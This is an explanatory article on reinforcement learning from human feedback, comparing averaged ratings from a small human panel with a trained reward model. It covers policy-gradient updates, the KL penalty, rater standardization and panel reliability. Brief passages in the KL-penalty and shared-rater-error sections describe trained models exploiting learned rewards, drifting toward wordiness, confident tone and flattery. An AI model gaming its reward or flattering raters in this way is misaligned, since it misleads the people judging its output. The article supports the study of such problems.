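# Human feedback in reinforcement learning: averaging a small panel of raters versus training a reward model

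## From human judgments to a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system on people's opinions of its output. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to teach software to play Atari games and move simulated robots. AI companies later applied it to language models, including ChatGPT. The method suits tasks in which people can recognize a good result more easily than they can define one, such as writing a funny joke or a tactful letter.

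A training algorithm needs a numerical score for every text the model produces during training. Developers can have a few people score each text and average the results, or they can collect some human judgments and train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict how people would judge the other texts. The algorithm uses either kind of score in the same calculation, which explains why the supply of scores matters so much.

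### Policy and reward

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a prompt x, such as a user's question, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the response y is complete. The probability of the whole response, p(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of the drawn tokens. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and here the policy is the language model being trained. Training adjusts the model's weights, also called its parameters and written θ.

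Most developers start with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good responses as targets and training raises the probability of each token in them. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own response without a target text, and the only training signal is the reward r, a number for how good that response was. Each response needs a reward to be useful for training, because the algorithm uses the reward to determine whether to make the response more or less probable.

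Rewards given to earlier responses are little help in later training. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the vocabulary size of Meta's LLaMA models as 32,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10^450 different strings of 100 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but so many remain that a policy seldom writes the same long response twice. The simplest algorithms also require on-policy samples, meaning responses drawn from the current version of the policy, which changes with every update. Training often runs for thousands or even millions of batches, according to the *Reinforcement Learning* chapter of Nathan Lambert's online textbook on RLHF, and each batch brings new responses that need rewards.

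### One policy-gradient update

Suppose the policy samples a response y to the prompt x, and the response receives the reward r. A plain rule for using it, REINFORCE, goes back to a 1992 paper by Ronald Williams. It changes the parameters by

Δθ = α (r − b) ∇ log p(y | x).

The last factor, the gradient of the log-probability, gives the direction in which a small change in the parameters raises the probability of y fastest. α is a small positive step size, and b is the baseline, a reference level for the reward. The update makes y more probable if r is above b and less probable if r is below b. The larger the gap between r and b, the larger the update.

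The rule follows from the aim of making the average reward of the policy's responses as large as possible. For a given prompt x, that average is the sum of p(y | x) r(y) over all possible responses y. Its gradient is the sum of r(y) ∇p(y | x), which equals the sum of p(y | x) r(y) ∇log p(y | x) because ∇p = p ∇log p. This last sum is itself an average over responses drawn from the policy, so a trainer can estimate it from a handful of samples. The reward enters only as a multiplier, so the trainer needs neither a formula for r nor its slope, and a number that a person typed in works as well as one that a network computed.

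To see what the baseline does, suppose the policy has only two possible responses, A and B, and a single parameter θ, with p(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0, each response has probability one half, the gradient of log p(A) is +0.5 and the gradient of log p(B) is −0.5. People score A at 4 and B at 3. With a step size of 1 and no baseline, drawing A moves θ up by 2, and drawing B moves it down by 1.5. The average move of +0.25 is in the right direction, but any single move depends mostly on which response is drawn. One draw of B cuts the probability of A, the better response, from 50% to 18%. With a baseline of b = 3.5, drawing A moves θ by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and drawing B moves it by (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25. The average move is the same as before, but it no longer varies from draw to draw.

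In a real model some scatter always remains, but the average stays correct as long as b does not depend on which response the policy drew. This is because the probabilities of all responses sum to 1, so the terms that b contributes cancel out in the average.

Trainers can choose the baseline b in several ways. A running average of all past rewards takes almost no computation. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) prefer to sample several responses to the same prompt and use the mean reward of the others as the baseline for each response. If four responses earn 2, 3, 4 and 5, the best has a baseline of 3 and the worst a baseline of 4, so the update uses +2 for the best and −2 for the worst. This method needs several rewards per prompt, which adds little work when a network supplies them but much more when people do.

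Many RLHF systems have used a more elaborate algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). It treats each token as a separate action, uses an extra network to estimate how well an unfinished response is going, and limits how far one update can move the policy. Ahmadian and colleagues doubted that language models need this complexity, since a pretrained policy already concentrates its probability on a few tokens and the reward arrives only at the end of the response. In their experiments with Llama and Pythia models, a plain policy-gradient method beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, and PPO's limit on update size applied less than 5% of the time. The simple rule is therefore a credible training method, at least when the rewards come from a trained network, as theirs did.

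### The KL penalty

Maximizing the reward alone tends to ruin the text. Lambert, in *Regularization*, lists some of the symptoms: repeated text, switches from one language to another, reasoning that is easy to follow and ends in a badly wrong answer. The usual remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the reference model, and to take a deduction from the reward as the policy drifts away from it:

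R = r − β log [ p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x) ].

R then replaces r in the update. If the policy and the reference model give y the same probability, the logarithm is zero and there is no deduction. If the policy makes every token of a 100-token response 10% more probable than the reference model does, the logarithm is 100 × log 1.1, or about 9.5. With β = 0.05, the deduction is then about 0.48, nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, so the deduction is called the KL penalty. The penalty is largest for responses that the reference model would almost never have produced.

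The coefficient β determines how far a given difference in reward moves the policy from the reference model. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward gives each response its reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If one response earns a point more than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 2.7 when β = 1 and about 7.4 when β = 0.5. When ratings are used as rewards, stretching the rating scale therefore has the same effect as shrinking β.

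The penalty needs no human time because a computer calculates it from the two models' probabilities. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still included it in 2026. He reports in *Lecture 10* of his course on the same material that some recent recipes for models that carry out long tasks with software tools, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi, leave it out. He considers a reward based on an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, much harder to exploit than a learned approximation of people's preferences.

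### Ratings and comparisons

People can express the judgment behind r as a rating or a comparison. For the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue," a rater might give one response a 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is a rating, or read two responses, A and B, and mark A as better, which is a comparison. Each recorded rating or comparison is a label.

Ratings and comparisons can both use a numbered scale. Lambert's *Preference Data* shows a common five-point scale for comparisons that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". A 4 on this scale means that B is somewhat better than A, but both may be very bad. Some early projects used eight points to rule out ties, though they trained only on which response had won.

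A rating is a number attached to one response, so a trainer can use it directly as the reward r. A comparison such as "A beat B" doesn't give A a value. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that comparisons need a model that turns many of them into a score for each response. The model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which links the gap between two scores to the probability that one response wins. Ratings can also train such a model.

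Common practice favours comparisons over scores. Chaudhari and colleagues expect that choosing the better response takes less effort and produces fewer inconsistencies than giving a precise score. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people in some of their domains. Ranking nominally yields more training data as well. A rater who ranks nine responses produces 36 pairwise comparisons, whereas scoring them produces nine ratings. Those 36 are far from independent, however, because the eight comparisons between neighbours in the ranking determine the rest. Comparisons also don't measure how good either response is on its own, so the preferred one may still be wrong.

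### Two routes to a reward

In the direct route, the policy generates a batch of responses during training, and a small panel of people rates each one. The average rating, perhaps after a correction for strict and lenient raters, becomes the panel reward. The training algorithm uses this reward to update the policy's parameters, and the updated policy generates the next batch for the panel to rate.

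With a reward model, people label a sample of responses, usually by comparing them, before the reinforcement learning loop begins. The trainer then fits a neural network, the reward model, to those labels. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, and from then on it scores whatever the policy writes. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* compares it to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, the game or physical setting that supplies the rewards, except that developers train the reward model on human preferences.

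Averaging the panel's ratings directly avoids reward-model error but requires human time at every training step. Training a reward model requires human time only once, or in practice in a few rounds, but the model's mistakes become part of the training signal.

A hypothetical run with 1,000 updates, 64 responses per update and five raters per response would need 320,000 ratings and would stop 1,000 times to wait for the panel. Doubling the length of the run would double the number of ratings. With a reward model, the developer chooses how many labels to collect, and a longer run adds only computing time.

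The same consideration drove the early work. Christiano and colleagues called human feedback "prohibitively expensive" as a direct reward for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Some earlier experiments had used feedback this way, and their systems learned only in episodes where a human trainer gave it. Christiano's contractors instead compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips, taking three to five seconds per comparison on average. Between 30 minutes and five hours of comparisons per task was enough for the system to learn most of the games and robot movements. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. These times do not apply to language models, because a written answer takes far longer to judge than a two-second clip, but slower judgments, if anything, strengthen the case for methods that need fewer of them.

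Using panel ratings directly looks better in terms of error, because the reward records what people thought of the actual response. Their opinions may be noisy, but they are used in the update without a model in between. A reward model can be wrong about what people would have thought. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that labels cover a tiny share of all possible prompts and responses, that many different functions fit those labels perfectly, and that almost all of these functions assign wrong rewards elsewhere. Training makes this problem worse, because each update can move the policy further from the responses that people labelled.

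The case for a reward model rests on the idea that judging a text is easier to learn than writing one. If so, the reward model's error should fall faster with each additional label than the policy's would. Chaudhari and colleagues describe this as the premise of the approach. It is an empirical premise, and it can hold for one task and number of labels but fail for another.

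## Using the average rating of a small panel as the reward

The policy generates several responses to the same prompt, and the same few people score all of them. The trainer has to put the scores on a common scale before averaging them to get the panel reward.

### From ratings to an update

Raters work separately, and each sees the responses in a freshly shuffled order. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues explain in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* that people tend to favour the first or last item they see, and that they tire, so their later judgments may be less careful. If every rater saw the same order, these effects would fall on the same responses each time, and averaging would not remove them. Separate shuffles spread the effects over different responses, so they partly cancel out.

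Some rating studies take further precautions. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), annotators judged pairs of AI-generated images and could answer "cannot tell". Each block of 100 prompts also came with 10 catch items, in which one of the images belonged to an unrelated prompt. A rater who prefers the unrelated image is probably not paying attention. The ratings were used to evaluate models, but the same checks would suit a panel whose scores are used to train a model.

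The trainer then standardizes each rater's scores. If a rater's scores for a set of responses have mean m and standard deviation d, the score s becomes

z = (s − m) / d.

Here d is the population standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from m. A z of 1 means the rating is one standard deviation above this rater's average. The panel reward for a response is the average of its z values across the raters.

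Suppose three raters score four responses, A to D, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Response | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Standardized scores | Panel reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 5 | 1.41, 1.41, 1.63 | 1.49 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 | −1.41, −1.41, −0.82 | −1.21 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0, 0, −0.82 | −0.27 |

Rater 1 is lenient, with a mean of 4, and rater 2 is harsh, with a mean of 2. Rater 2 always scores two points lower than rater 1, so their standardized scores are identical. Rater 3 has a mean of 3 and a wider spread, with a standard deviation of 1.22 compared with 0.71 for the other two.

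The four rewards average to zero, so the baseline b can be zero. The update then makes B more probable, C less probable and D slightly less probable. A's reward equals the baseline, so A contributes nothing to the update.

A hypothetical policy that can write only these four responses illustrates the size of the changes. Each response has its own parameter θ and a probability proportional to e^θ, and all four start at 25%. With a step size of 1, averaging the update over the four responses raises B to about 35% and lowers C to 18% and D to 23%. A falls to 24% only because the probabilities must sum to 1. In a real model, all responses share the same parameters, so the update also changes the probabilities of similar texts that nobody has rated.

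Standardizing also stretches or shrinks the rating scale, so a trainer who uses a KL penalty has to choose β for the standardized scores.

### Harsh and lenient raters

In this example the raw averages are 3, 4.33, 2 and 2.67. Subtracting their mean of 3 gives 0, 1.33, −1 and −0.33, which would push the policy in nearly the same direction as the standardized rewards. When every rater scores every response, a harsh rater who takes two points off everything lowers all the averages equally, and subtracting the baseline removes the effect. Standardizing then mainly stops raters who use a wide range of scores, such as rater 3, from counting more than the others.

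Differences in harshness distort the rewards when different people rate different responses. Suppose only the harsh rater 2 scores A, giving it a 2, and only the lenient rater 1 scores C, giving it a 3. C gets the higher raw rating, although all three raters would put A above C. Standardizing each score against that rater's usual scores gives A a 0 and C a −1.41, which restores the right order.

People use rating scales differently. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) had 16 university students rate machine translations from 1 to 5. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Standardizing each student's ratings raised alpha from 0.23 to 0.28, which suggests that some students favoured certain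 parts of the scale. Most of the disagreement remained, because standardizing cannot reconcile raters who rank the translations differently. An average of a few such ratings therefore still contains much chance error.

Standardizing can also distort the scores if the trainer applies it to only a few responses at a time. A rater who gives 3, 3, 3 and 4 sees one response as slightly better than the rest, while a rater who gives 1, 1, 1 and 5 sees one excellent response and three terrible ones. Both sets become −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. If a rater gives four equal scores, the standard deviation is zero and the formula fails, so the trainer has to set that rater's standardized scores to zero or leave them out.

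Calculating m and d from a rater's scores on many prompts largely avoids both problems, but it requires assigning responses to raters at random. Otherwise, a rater who received mostly poor responses would look harsh, and the correction would raise the rewards for those responses.

### Live and logged ratings

In live training, the panel scores new samples at every step, and training can't continue until the slowest rater has finished. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, people may take seconds to minutes to answer a query. They point out that in the work of Christiano and colleagues, a single labeller who departed from the usual schedule disrupted training on one task, even though that system had a reward model to supply rewards between ratings, which a live panel lacks.

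The alternative is to collect responses from one version of the policy, have people rate them once, and keep the prompts, responses and rewards in a log. Raters can then work at their own pace, and the trainer can reuse the log any number of times. The drawback is that all the responses come from an old policy, and no new ones are added during training.

Logged responses are off-policy, but a trainer can correct for this by weighting each response by p(y | x) / p_old(y | x), its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. A response that is twice as likely under the current policy counts double. The correction works on average if the old policy could have generated every response that the current one generates, but it can't provide a reward for a response missing from the log.

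Suppose the policy in the worked example had a fifth possible response, E, and all five started at 20%. If E isn't in the log, the same update lowers its probability to 19.5% however good or bad E is, because the change comes entirely from the other four. In live training, the policy would write E in about one of every five draws, and the panel would score it.

Systems that produce only their most probable output make this worse, because the log then contains only one response per prompt. Kreutzer and colleagues worked with such a log. They standardized each rater's ratings, averaged the results for each translation and rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1. Without a baseline, training on these rewards would raise the probability of every logged translation with a reward above zero, including bad ones. Their method divides each translation's probability by the total for its training batch,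 so raising one translation's share lowers the share of the others. The gradient for a translation is then proportional to its reward minus a baseline, which is a weighted average of the rewards in the batch.

Competition within the batch doesn't help with translations outside the log. A network with millions of parameters can score very well on 800 rated translations by memorizing which ones to repeat and which to avoid, without getting better at translating new sentences. Live training typically uses each response for one update and then replaces it with a new one, so memorizing it is of little use. Training on the logged ratings in this experiment produced only a small improvement, which Kreutzer and colleagues attributed to overfitting.

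More ratings aren't enough if the ratings are poor. Kreutzer and colleagues describe an earlier project that used 148,000 five-star ratings from users of an e-commerce site, covering about 70,000 translated product titles. Learning from these ratings failed. Simulated, noise-free feedback had worked in the same domain, so the researchers attributed the failure to unreliable ratings. Averaging about two ratings per title could do little to correct the errors.

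### COACH and TAMER

Researchers used live human feedback as a reward long before they trained language models this way. Around 2001, a software agent called Cobot learned how to behave in an online chat room from the feedback of several users, an early approach similar to using a panel. Users gave less feedback over time, which made learning harder.

One explanation is that people got tired, but they may also have judged the agent against what they had come to expect of it. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested the second idea by asking online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing certain cells. The researchers had programmed the dog's moves in advance. In the first two rounds, some workers saw a bad dog that walked straight through the forbidden cells, others a mediocre one that took a detour, and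 others a good one that took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

On a scale from −50 to 50, workers who had seen the bad dog gave the first step of the detour an average rating of +9.8, while those who had seen the mediocre dog gave it −18.3 and those who had seen the good dog gave it −10.8. Workers rated the same step positively or negatively depending on what the dog had done before. The evidence for finer distinctions is weaker, since the ratings for the mediocre and good dogs didn't differ significantly.

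MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm on this finding, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH). They proposed that a trainer's signal resembles the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better the action is than what the current policy does on average. This is the role that r − b plays in REINFORCE, so COACH can use the signal f directly:

Δθ = α f ∇ log p(a | s),

where a is the action and s the situation in which the agent took it. The trainer supplies the baseline mentally, by praising improvements and criticizing lapses. In a later version for deep neural networks, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), f is just −1, 0 or 1.

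In one test, a trainer used a game controller to send a small wheeled robot signals of −1, +1 or +4. The robot chose one of five actions every 33 milliseconds, faster than anyone can react, so COACH applied each signal to what the robot had been doing about 0.2 seconds earlier. COACH also kept a fading record of previous actions so that one signal could affect a whole sequence. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. These times are impressive, but the trainer was one of the researchers, and the policy was a simple function of hand-built image features, so it had far less to learn than a language model.

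COACH is also sensitive to how people give feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues showed that it converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, if the feedback matches the advantage. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues found that COACH can perform sub-optimally with three types of feedback that trainers might plausibly give. They proposed a variant that provably converges for all three.

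In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) instead fitted a model to the trainer's signals, using a framework called Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement (TAMER). TAMER compares each signal with the model's prediction and adjusts the model to reduce the error. The agent then chooses the action with the highest predicted signal. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris this way, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. The best self-taught programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, and their agents kept playing using the model's predictions.

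TAMER had a simple reward model eight years before Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments. It didn't need to train a separate policy, because the agent could check every possible placement of a Tetris piece and choose the one with the highest predicted reward. A language model can't compare all possible responses, so the later systems use the reward model to train a policy.

The two methods also use the same number differently. TAMER treats a signal as a measurement of how good an action is, while COACH uses it to make the action more or less probable. To show why this matters, MacGlashan and colleagues gave a TAMER robot many rapid rewards for staying still near a ball, and later a single reward for the same behavior. The robot then started to move, because the single reward was smaller than the earlier total and the model lowered its estimate for staying until it rated moving forward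 higher. Under COACH, any positive signal would have made staying more probable. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that whether such algorithms converge depends critically on whether people give the kind of feedback the algorithm assumes.

The dog experiment implies that a panel's ratings may drift. Raters who have grown used to good responses may give a 3 to a text they would have given a 4 a week earlier. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) describes a rating method that was also designed to allow for people changing their standards over time. In live training, standardizing each rater's scores within the current batch removes a uniform drift, because the rewards depend only on how the current responses compare. If a log combines ratings from different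 periods, the trainer has to standardize each period separately, which hides any real improvement between them.

### Direct human reward in 2025 and 2026

Few published examples of direct human reward for generative models date from these two years, and the clearest come from code editors. In September 2025, Cursor, which makes a code editor, described how it trains Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit. Users accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key or reject it by carrying on, and Cursor trains Tab on these decisions with a policy-gradient method. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor releases new versions throughout the day so that the data come from a recent policy. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours, according to ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale*.

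Training can also teach such a model when not to make a suggestion. If an accepted suggestion earned +3, a rejected one −1 and no suggestion 0, making a suggestion would raise the expected reward only if its chance of acceptance exceeded 25%. According to Cursor's own figures, the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. An acceptance shows only that the suggestion looked useful at that moment.

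RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the same loop. This version counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds, and it uses the result as the reward without a reward model. Cursor also trains Composer, its coding agent, on signals from live users, in rounds of about five hours. Cursor says the training objective is noisy even with on-policy data and that progress requires large batches.

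In all of these systems, a single user rather than a small panel judges each suggestion, and does so only once. The large number of judgments takes the place of averaging several opinions. The judgments cost almost nothing because users make them anyway as they work. A developer who has to recruit and pay raters lacks both the volume and the low cost.

Elsewhere, models have largely taken over the scoring during training. For the image generator in *Lens* (2026), the language model GPT-4.1-mini scores each new image 1 or 0 on each quality criterion. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) used a human panel to evaluate the trained models, with 12 experts who first agreed on the criteria and three independent judgments per question. Researchers who prefer ratings to comparisons also usually fit a reward model to the ratings, as Kharyal and colleagues did for simulated robots and White, Wu and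 colleagues (2024) did in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the usual reason, that human ratings are "costly, slow, and inconsistent".

### When a panel is practical

Those objections are much weaker when the task is short, the run needs few updates and people can judge each output at a glance. The robot behaviours met all three conditions. So did Tetris, where Knox and Stone told the trainers to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of training.

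A comparable job for a language model might be adjusting the tone of one-line notifications that it already writes acceptably. Fifty updates with eight responses each and three raters per response would take 1,200 ratings, which a small team could manage. The same people could rate responses throughout the run, which would make their standards easier to track, and the developer would not have to build and check a reward model.

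If the outputs were legal memos, 1,200 ratings would require 1,200 careful readings, many by people with legal training. The panel would be impractical even for a run of 50 updates.

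## How much error a panel's average contains

An average rating combines what people value in a response with several sources of error. Suppose five raters give an answer 4, 3, 5, 3 and 2, for an average of 3.4. Part of the spread is random: one rater misread a sentence, and another would have given a different score the day before. Scores may also differ because raters want different things, such as brevity or detail. The raters may also have made the same mistake, such as trusting a false claim because the answer stated it confidently, and no one could tell from the five scores. A larger panel reliably reduces only the random error.

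### Random error and panel size

A single judgment is a noisy measure even of the rater's own opinion. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI responses and repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but the figure is closer to the 50% expected from guessing than to 100%.

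The reliability of a single rating, ρ, is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between responses on which raters agree. If the total variance is 1, this common part is ρ and the error is 1 − ρ. When raters make independent errors, averaging k ratings leaves the common part unchanged and divides the error variance by k. The reliability of the average is therefore

ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k) = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

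This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910. Psychologists use it to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when they add questions, and here the raters take the place of the questions.

Ellis and Sijtsma (2024), in *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula*, showed that a test's reliability approaches 1 at the rate the formula gives even if its questions are not interchangeable, provided they are drawn at random and their errors are uncorrelated. In their simulations, however, the formula could overestimate the reliability of short tests that measured several attributes. A small panel whose members judge by different criteria resembles such a test.

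For standardized five-point ratings of translations, the agreement between raters was 0.28. With ρ = 0.28, the formula gives these values:

| Raters per response | Reliability of the average | Chance of ranking two responses correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 68% |
| 3 | 0.54 | 76% |
| 5 | 0.66 | 80% |
| 16 | 0.86 | 88% |
| 24 | 0.90 | 90% |

The last column assumes two randomly chosen responses and normally distributed scores and errors. "Correctly" means in the order that an unlimited number of similar raters would choose. Going from one rater to five raises reliability by 0.38, while going from 16 to 24 adds only 0.04.

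Expert raters don't necessarily make more accurate individual judgments. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practicing lawyers judged AI-written legal work generated at three quality levels. Individual comparisons matched the intended order about 67% of the time, while scores based on a detailed list of criteria matched it only about 54% of the time.

The 0.28 is a Krippendorff's alpha, so using it as ρ is an approximation. Statisticians usually estimate ρ with an intraclass correlation (ICC), which splits the variance of the ratings into parts due to responses, raters and remaining error. According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, alpha and the ICC are the same for two raters who score on an evenly spaced scale.

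In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had about nine people rate each of 200 written AI responses from 1 to 100. Alpha (0.228) was again close to the single-rater ICC (0.241). The ICC for the average of all the raters was 0.738, which is what the Spearman-Brown formula predicts from 0.241. This match doesn't independently confirm the formula, because both ICCs come from the same estimated variances.

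Alpha and the ICC can diverge when raters use the scale very differently. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated emotional texts written by several AI systems, and their average ratings were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Alpha was 0.014 and the single-rater ICC was 0.116, which would imply reliabilities of 0.04 and 0.28, respectively, for the average of the three raters. Standardizing each rater's scores removes such differences in average rating, which makes the approximation safer for the translation ratings.

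In *Better Together*, a study of how people grade intelligence reports, the reliability of the average rose from 0.50 with two raters to 0.61 with three and 0.90 with fifteen. The last two figures are close to the 0.60 and 0.88 that the Spearman-Brown formula predicts from the two-rater figure.

### Errors that raters share

Reliability measures agreement, and people can agree on a mistake. If every rater gives long answers an extra half point, this counts towards the common part and raises ρ. Yang and colleagues caution that raters who agree may be responding to surface features only loosely related to quality.

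Suppose each rater's error has variance s² and the errors of any two raters have correlation c. The sum of k errors then has k variances of s² and k(k − 1) covariances of cs². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the mean:

s² (c + (1 − c)/k).

As the panel grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first stays at cs². With s² = 1 and a correlation of c = 0.2, the variance is 0.36 for five raters, 0.25 for 16 and just over 0.20 for 1,000. Five raters with independent errors would have a variance of 0.20, so no panel with this correlation can be more accurate than they are.

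According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), nobody has directly measured this correlation among the people who label responses for RLHF, but similar working conditions and exposure to the same content may raise it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.206 among ten AI judges, which makes their votes about as informative as 3.5 independent ones.

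Studies of numerical estimates provide a rough comparison for human raters. In *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, averages became more accurate as the crowd grew, but the gains beyond 20 people were very small. Gains would also diminish if people's errors were independent, so this result alone doesn't prove that the crowd had reached a level of error that adding people couldn't reduce. The study also found benefits in combining intuitive with analytical judgments, which suggests choosing raters who are unlikely to make the same mistakes.

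A shared error that adds the same amount to every response does no harm, because the baseline removes it from the update. A shared error does harm when it depends on a feature that varies between responses. Suppose raters unconsciously add 0.2 points for every extra 100 words. Answer A has 150 words and deserves a 3.8, and answer B has 450 words and deserves a 3.5. B's extra 300 words gain it 0.6 points relative to A, which raises its expected rating to 4.1. A panel of five may still rate A higher because of random error, but a panel of 500 will almost always rate B higher.

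Length influences ratings of AI responses. Broukhim and colleagues found that the same increase in length went with ratings about 4.9 points higher on a 100-point scale when people read the responses and 3.5 points higher when they heard them. Some of the longer responses may have been better, but the results of a medical study, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), are harder to explain that way. The responses that won its clinical comparisons were systematically longer, and preference was negatively associated with the measures of safety.

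The size of the effect varies. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes it as consistent but modest in its preference data, where chosen responses were only slightly longer on average than rejected ones. But even a modest effect matters in training, because the policy can produce far longer responses than those the raters first saw.

Confident tone is another such feature. According to a review of such effects in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), Hosking and colleagues found in 2024 that people judge assertive responses to be more factual than they are. People also favour responses that agree with them. Lambert considers wordiness easier to detect and correct than flattery, which raters may reward without being told to.

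Correcting for one feature can also cause new errors. A trainer could estimate how much ratings rise with length and subtract that amount, but users sometimes need the longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work on two methods that made reward models less sensitive to length. Both methods lowered the models' overall accuracy and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people preferred the longer response. The paper also warns that removing the advantage of length can cause training to push models towards flattery and expressions of confidence instead.

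### When raters want different things

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that suits one user but seems too long to another. Neither user is mistaken, and each would probably give the same opinion again. Repeated ratings from the same person can therefore help distinguish lasting differences between raters from random error.

In the translation study that produced the 0.28, Kreutzer and colleagues also had students score some translations twice. The students agreed with their own earlier scores at an average alpha of 0.40. If alpha is treated as a share of variance, about 0.28 of the variance in a single rating came from a common view, 0.12 from lasting differences between students and 0.60 from random error. Averaging repeated ratings from one student would reduce only the random error, so the average's reliability as a measure of the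 common view could not exceed 0.28/0.40, or 0.70. Averaging one rating from each of six students would give the same reliability.

Lasting differences between raters can decide which system comes out ahead. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, the differences between AI systems looked highly significant against random error. But the three raters favoured different systems, and the overall differences between systems were not significant when measured against that variation (p = 0.76). A different system might well have come out ahead with three other raters.

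*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people sometimes choose a response without having a preference, because the task requires an answer. A divided panel may therefore contain people with opposing values, weak opinions or no opinion.

A panel's average doesn't show how much the raters disagree. Ratings of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 3 have the same mean as ratings of 5, 5, 3, 1 and 1. If a trainer uses the mean as the reward, an answer that every rater finds passable receives the same reward as one that some love and others hate.

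A small panel also makes the result depend heavily on who takes part. If 60% of users prefer a detailed answer and 40% a short one, a majority of five randomly chosen users will prefer the short answer 32% of the time. When a share p of the population prefers a response, the share in a random panel of m people has variance p(1 − p)/m (*Judging with Confidence*, 2025). With p = 0.4, the standard deviation is 22 percentage points for five people and 7 for 50.

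If a trainer draws new raters for each prompt, the errors that come from who happens to be on the panel largely cancel out over a long training run. They don't cancel if the same five people rate everything, because those people's tastes influence every update.

Recruiting from a different group can also change the labels. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of responses. On the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other, the two groups gave different labels for 23.6% and named opposite winners for 9.2%. Some of these reversals must be due to chance, since only two people from each group judged each pair, and the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs across the whole dataset.

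The two groups nevertheless ranked the six AI models that had written the responses identically. Over thousands of comparisons, many of the differences cancelled out. But Jha calculated that with ten models, switching groups would change the rank of at least one with a probability of 0.86. Cancellation also helps less in training, where each reward changes the probability of a particular response, so too high a reward for a medical answer doesn't correct too low a reward for a poem.

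### One score for people with different preferences

Comparisons create a further problem because they record which response a person prefers but not how strongly. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) considered a trainer who pools comparisons from people with different preferences and fits one Bradley-Terry score to each response. They proved that the scores rank the responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule that ranks options by how often each beats the others on average.

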